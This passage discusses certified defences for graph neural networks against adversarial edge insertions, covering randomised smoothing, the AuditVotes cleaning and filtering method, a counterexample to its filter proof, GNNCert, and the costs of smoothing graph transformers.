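Randomised smoothing certifies a new model, which takes the majority vote of the original model's predictions on randomly altered copies of the graph. In every copy, each missing edge is added with probability $p_+$ and each existing edge is removed with probability $p_-$.

The proof works because a few added edges hardly change which copies are likely. Suppose there are two classes, with $p_+ = 0.1$ and $p_- = 0.6$. An edge that the attacker adds appears in 10% of the copies of the clean graph and 40% of the copies of the attacked graph. Suppose also that class A gets 95% of the votes on the clean graph. The worst case is that all copies without the new edge vote for A, because these become rarer after the attack. They make up 90% of the clean copies, so half of the remaining 10% must also vote for A to reach 95%. After the attack, A still gets at least $0.6 + 0.5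 \times 0.4 = 80\%$ of the votes.

For two, three and four added edges, the same calculation gives 73%, 61% and 49%, so the certificate covers three edges. If A had started with 99% of the votes, the certificate would cover eight. In practice the exact vote shares are unknown, so the defender estimates them cautiously from a large sample.

The drawback is that random edges damage the graph, as in the earlier example of 394,000 false edges in Cora-ML. In AuditVotes, Lai and colleagues try to solve this with two additions. The first cleans each random copy before classification, deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adding edges between similar ones. The noise doesn't affect features, so the program calculates all the similarities in advance. The second filters out the classifier's low-confidence votes.

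Lai and colleagues used 10,000 copies and tested the method mainly on GCNs, but also on APPNP, another message-passing network. For insertions of up to 20 edges on Citeseer, cleaning raised the accuracy on the clean graph from 14.7% to 70.9%. Cleaning and filtering together raised the certified accuracy, the share of nodes that the model provably still classifies correctly, from 14.7% to 72.6%. Running time rose by less than 1%.

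The starting model was equally accurate with and without an attack, probably because the noise left it predicting one class for almost every node, which made it robust but useless as a classifier. Twenty new edges are more than five times the average degree in Citeseer, enough to change the true class of many nodes. Since the cleaning step rebuilds the graph from the features, part of the certified accuracy may come from ignoring the original edges. Comparing the model with a classifier that uses only features would show how much.

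#### A gap in the filter's proof

Lai and colleagues state that the certificate holds for any filter that depends only on the random copy. Their theorem uses the vote shares after filtering, and in that form it is false. A counterexample uses the same noise as before and an attacker who adds three edges. The classifier votes for A if a copy contains none of these edges and for B if it contains two or three. If a copy contains exactly one, the classifier has low confidence and the filter discards its vote.

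On the clean graph, A gets 96% of the remaining votes, and the theorem certifies the prediction against three edges. On the attacked graph, A gets only 38% and loses. The attacker succeeds because the filter discards many of the copies that would have counted for A in the proof.

Calculating the shares over all copies, including those with discarded votes, fixes the proof. In the example, A's share is then 73%, and the certificate correctly fails. The gap affects only results that use the filter, so the certificate for cleaning alone still holds.

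#### Tests with actual attacks

AuditVotes also kept 83.3% accuracy on Cora-ML when tested against Nettack and IG-attack, which could change five edges per node. IG-attack scores each edge by averaging gradients as the edge's value varies between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). In their usual form, neither attack accounts for the cleaning or the voting, so these tests were probably non-adaptive. An adaptive attacker could add edges between nodes with similar features but different classes, which the cleaning step tends to keep. A valid certificate covers this attacker too, so it is stronger evidence than the 83.3%.

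### Smoothing a graph transformer

Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so in principle it also works for a graph transformer, provided each vote depends only on the random copy of the graph. The classifier therefore has to compute its positional encodings from that copy.

If a developer instead computes the encodings once from the input graph and uses them for all 10,000 copies, an edge the attacker adds changes the encodings in every copy, including those from which the noise has removed the edge. All the votes could change at once, so the proof no longer applies. If the developer stores encodings from an earlier graph that the attacker can't change, the certificate is valid, but only until the next refresh.

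Recomputing the encodings on each random copy of the graph also makes them less useful. With 10% noise, each node in Cora-ML gets about 280 random links, and two nodes share 28 neighbours on average. Nearly every pair is then at most two steps apart, so shortest-path distances contain almost no information. The developer would have to clean each copy before computing the encodings from it. The certificate stays valid because the cleaned graph also depends only on the random copy.

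Each prediction then requires 10,000 sets of encodings and 10,000 runs of the transformer, although the same copies can be used for every node in the graph. At one second per copy, this takes almost three hours. Computing all Laplacian eigenvectors for Cora-ML takes about 22 billion operations, or $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ for 10,000 copies. The shortcuts for updating encodings after one added edge don't help, because the copies differ in thousands of edges. The computation is much more manageable on graphs the size of those in CLUSTER.

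Another scheme, GNNCert, needs far fewer copies. It uses a hash function to divide the edges into a fixed number of groups and classifies the graph once with each group. An added edge falls into one group, so it can change only one vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most two. With 60 groups and a vote of 40 to 20, the prediction is safe against nine added edges. Lai and colleagues found that their cleaning step raised this scheme's clean accuracy on Cora-ML by 12.7% and its certified accuracy by 13.9%.

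A transformer would need only 60 sets of encodings here, again computed separately for each group. But with 60 groups, Cora-ML would have only about 133 edges per group for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes would have no edges and the Laplacian would have many repeated eigenvalues. The cleaning step would have to restore enough edges to make the encodings informative.

### Why a stable encoding is not a certificate

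The stability proofs for PEG, SPE and PEARL don't limit how the rest of the model responds, which a certificate would also require. Suppose that no permitted set of edges moves the encodings by more than $\varepsilon$, that the margin changes by at most $K$ for each unit of movement, and that the edges change the margin by at most $\beta$ through the model's other layers. The prediction is then safe if

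$$m_t > K\varepsilon + \beta.$$

A stability proof gives only $\varepsilon$. A useful $K$ is hard to find for a transformer because raw attention scores multiply two node vectors, so the output can become more sensitive as the vectors grow.
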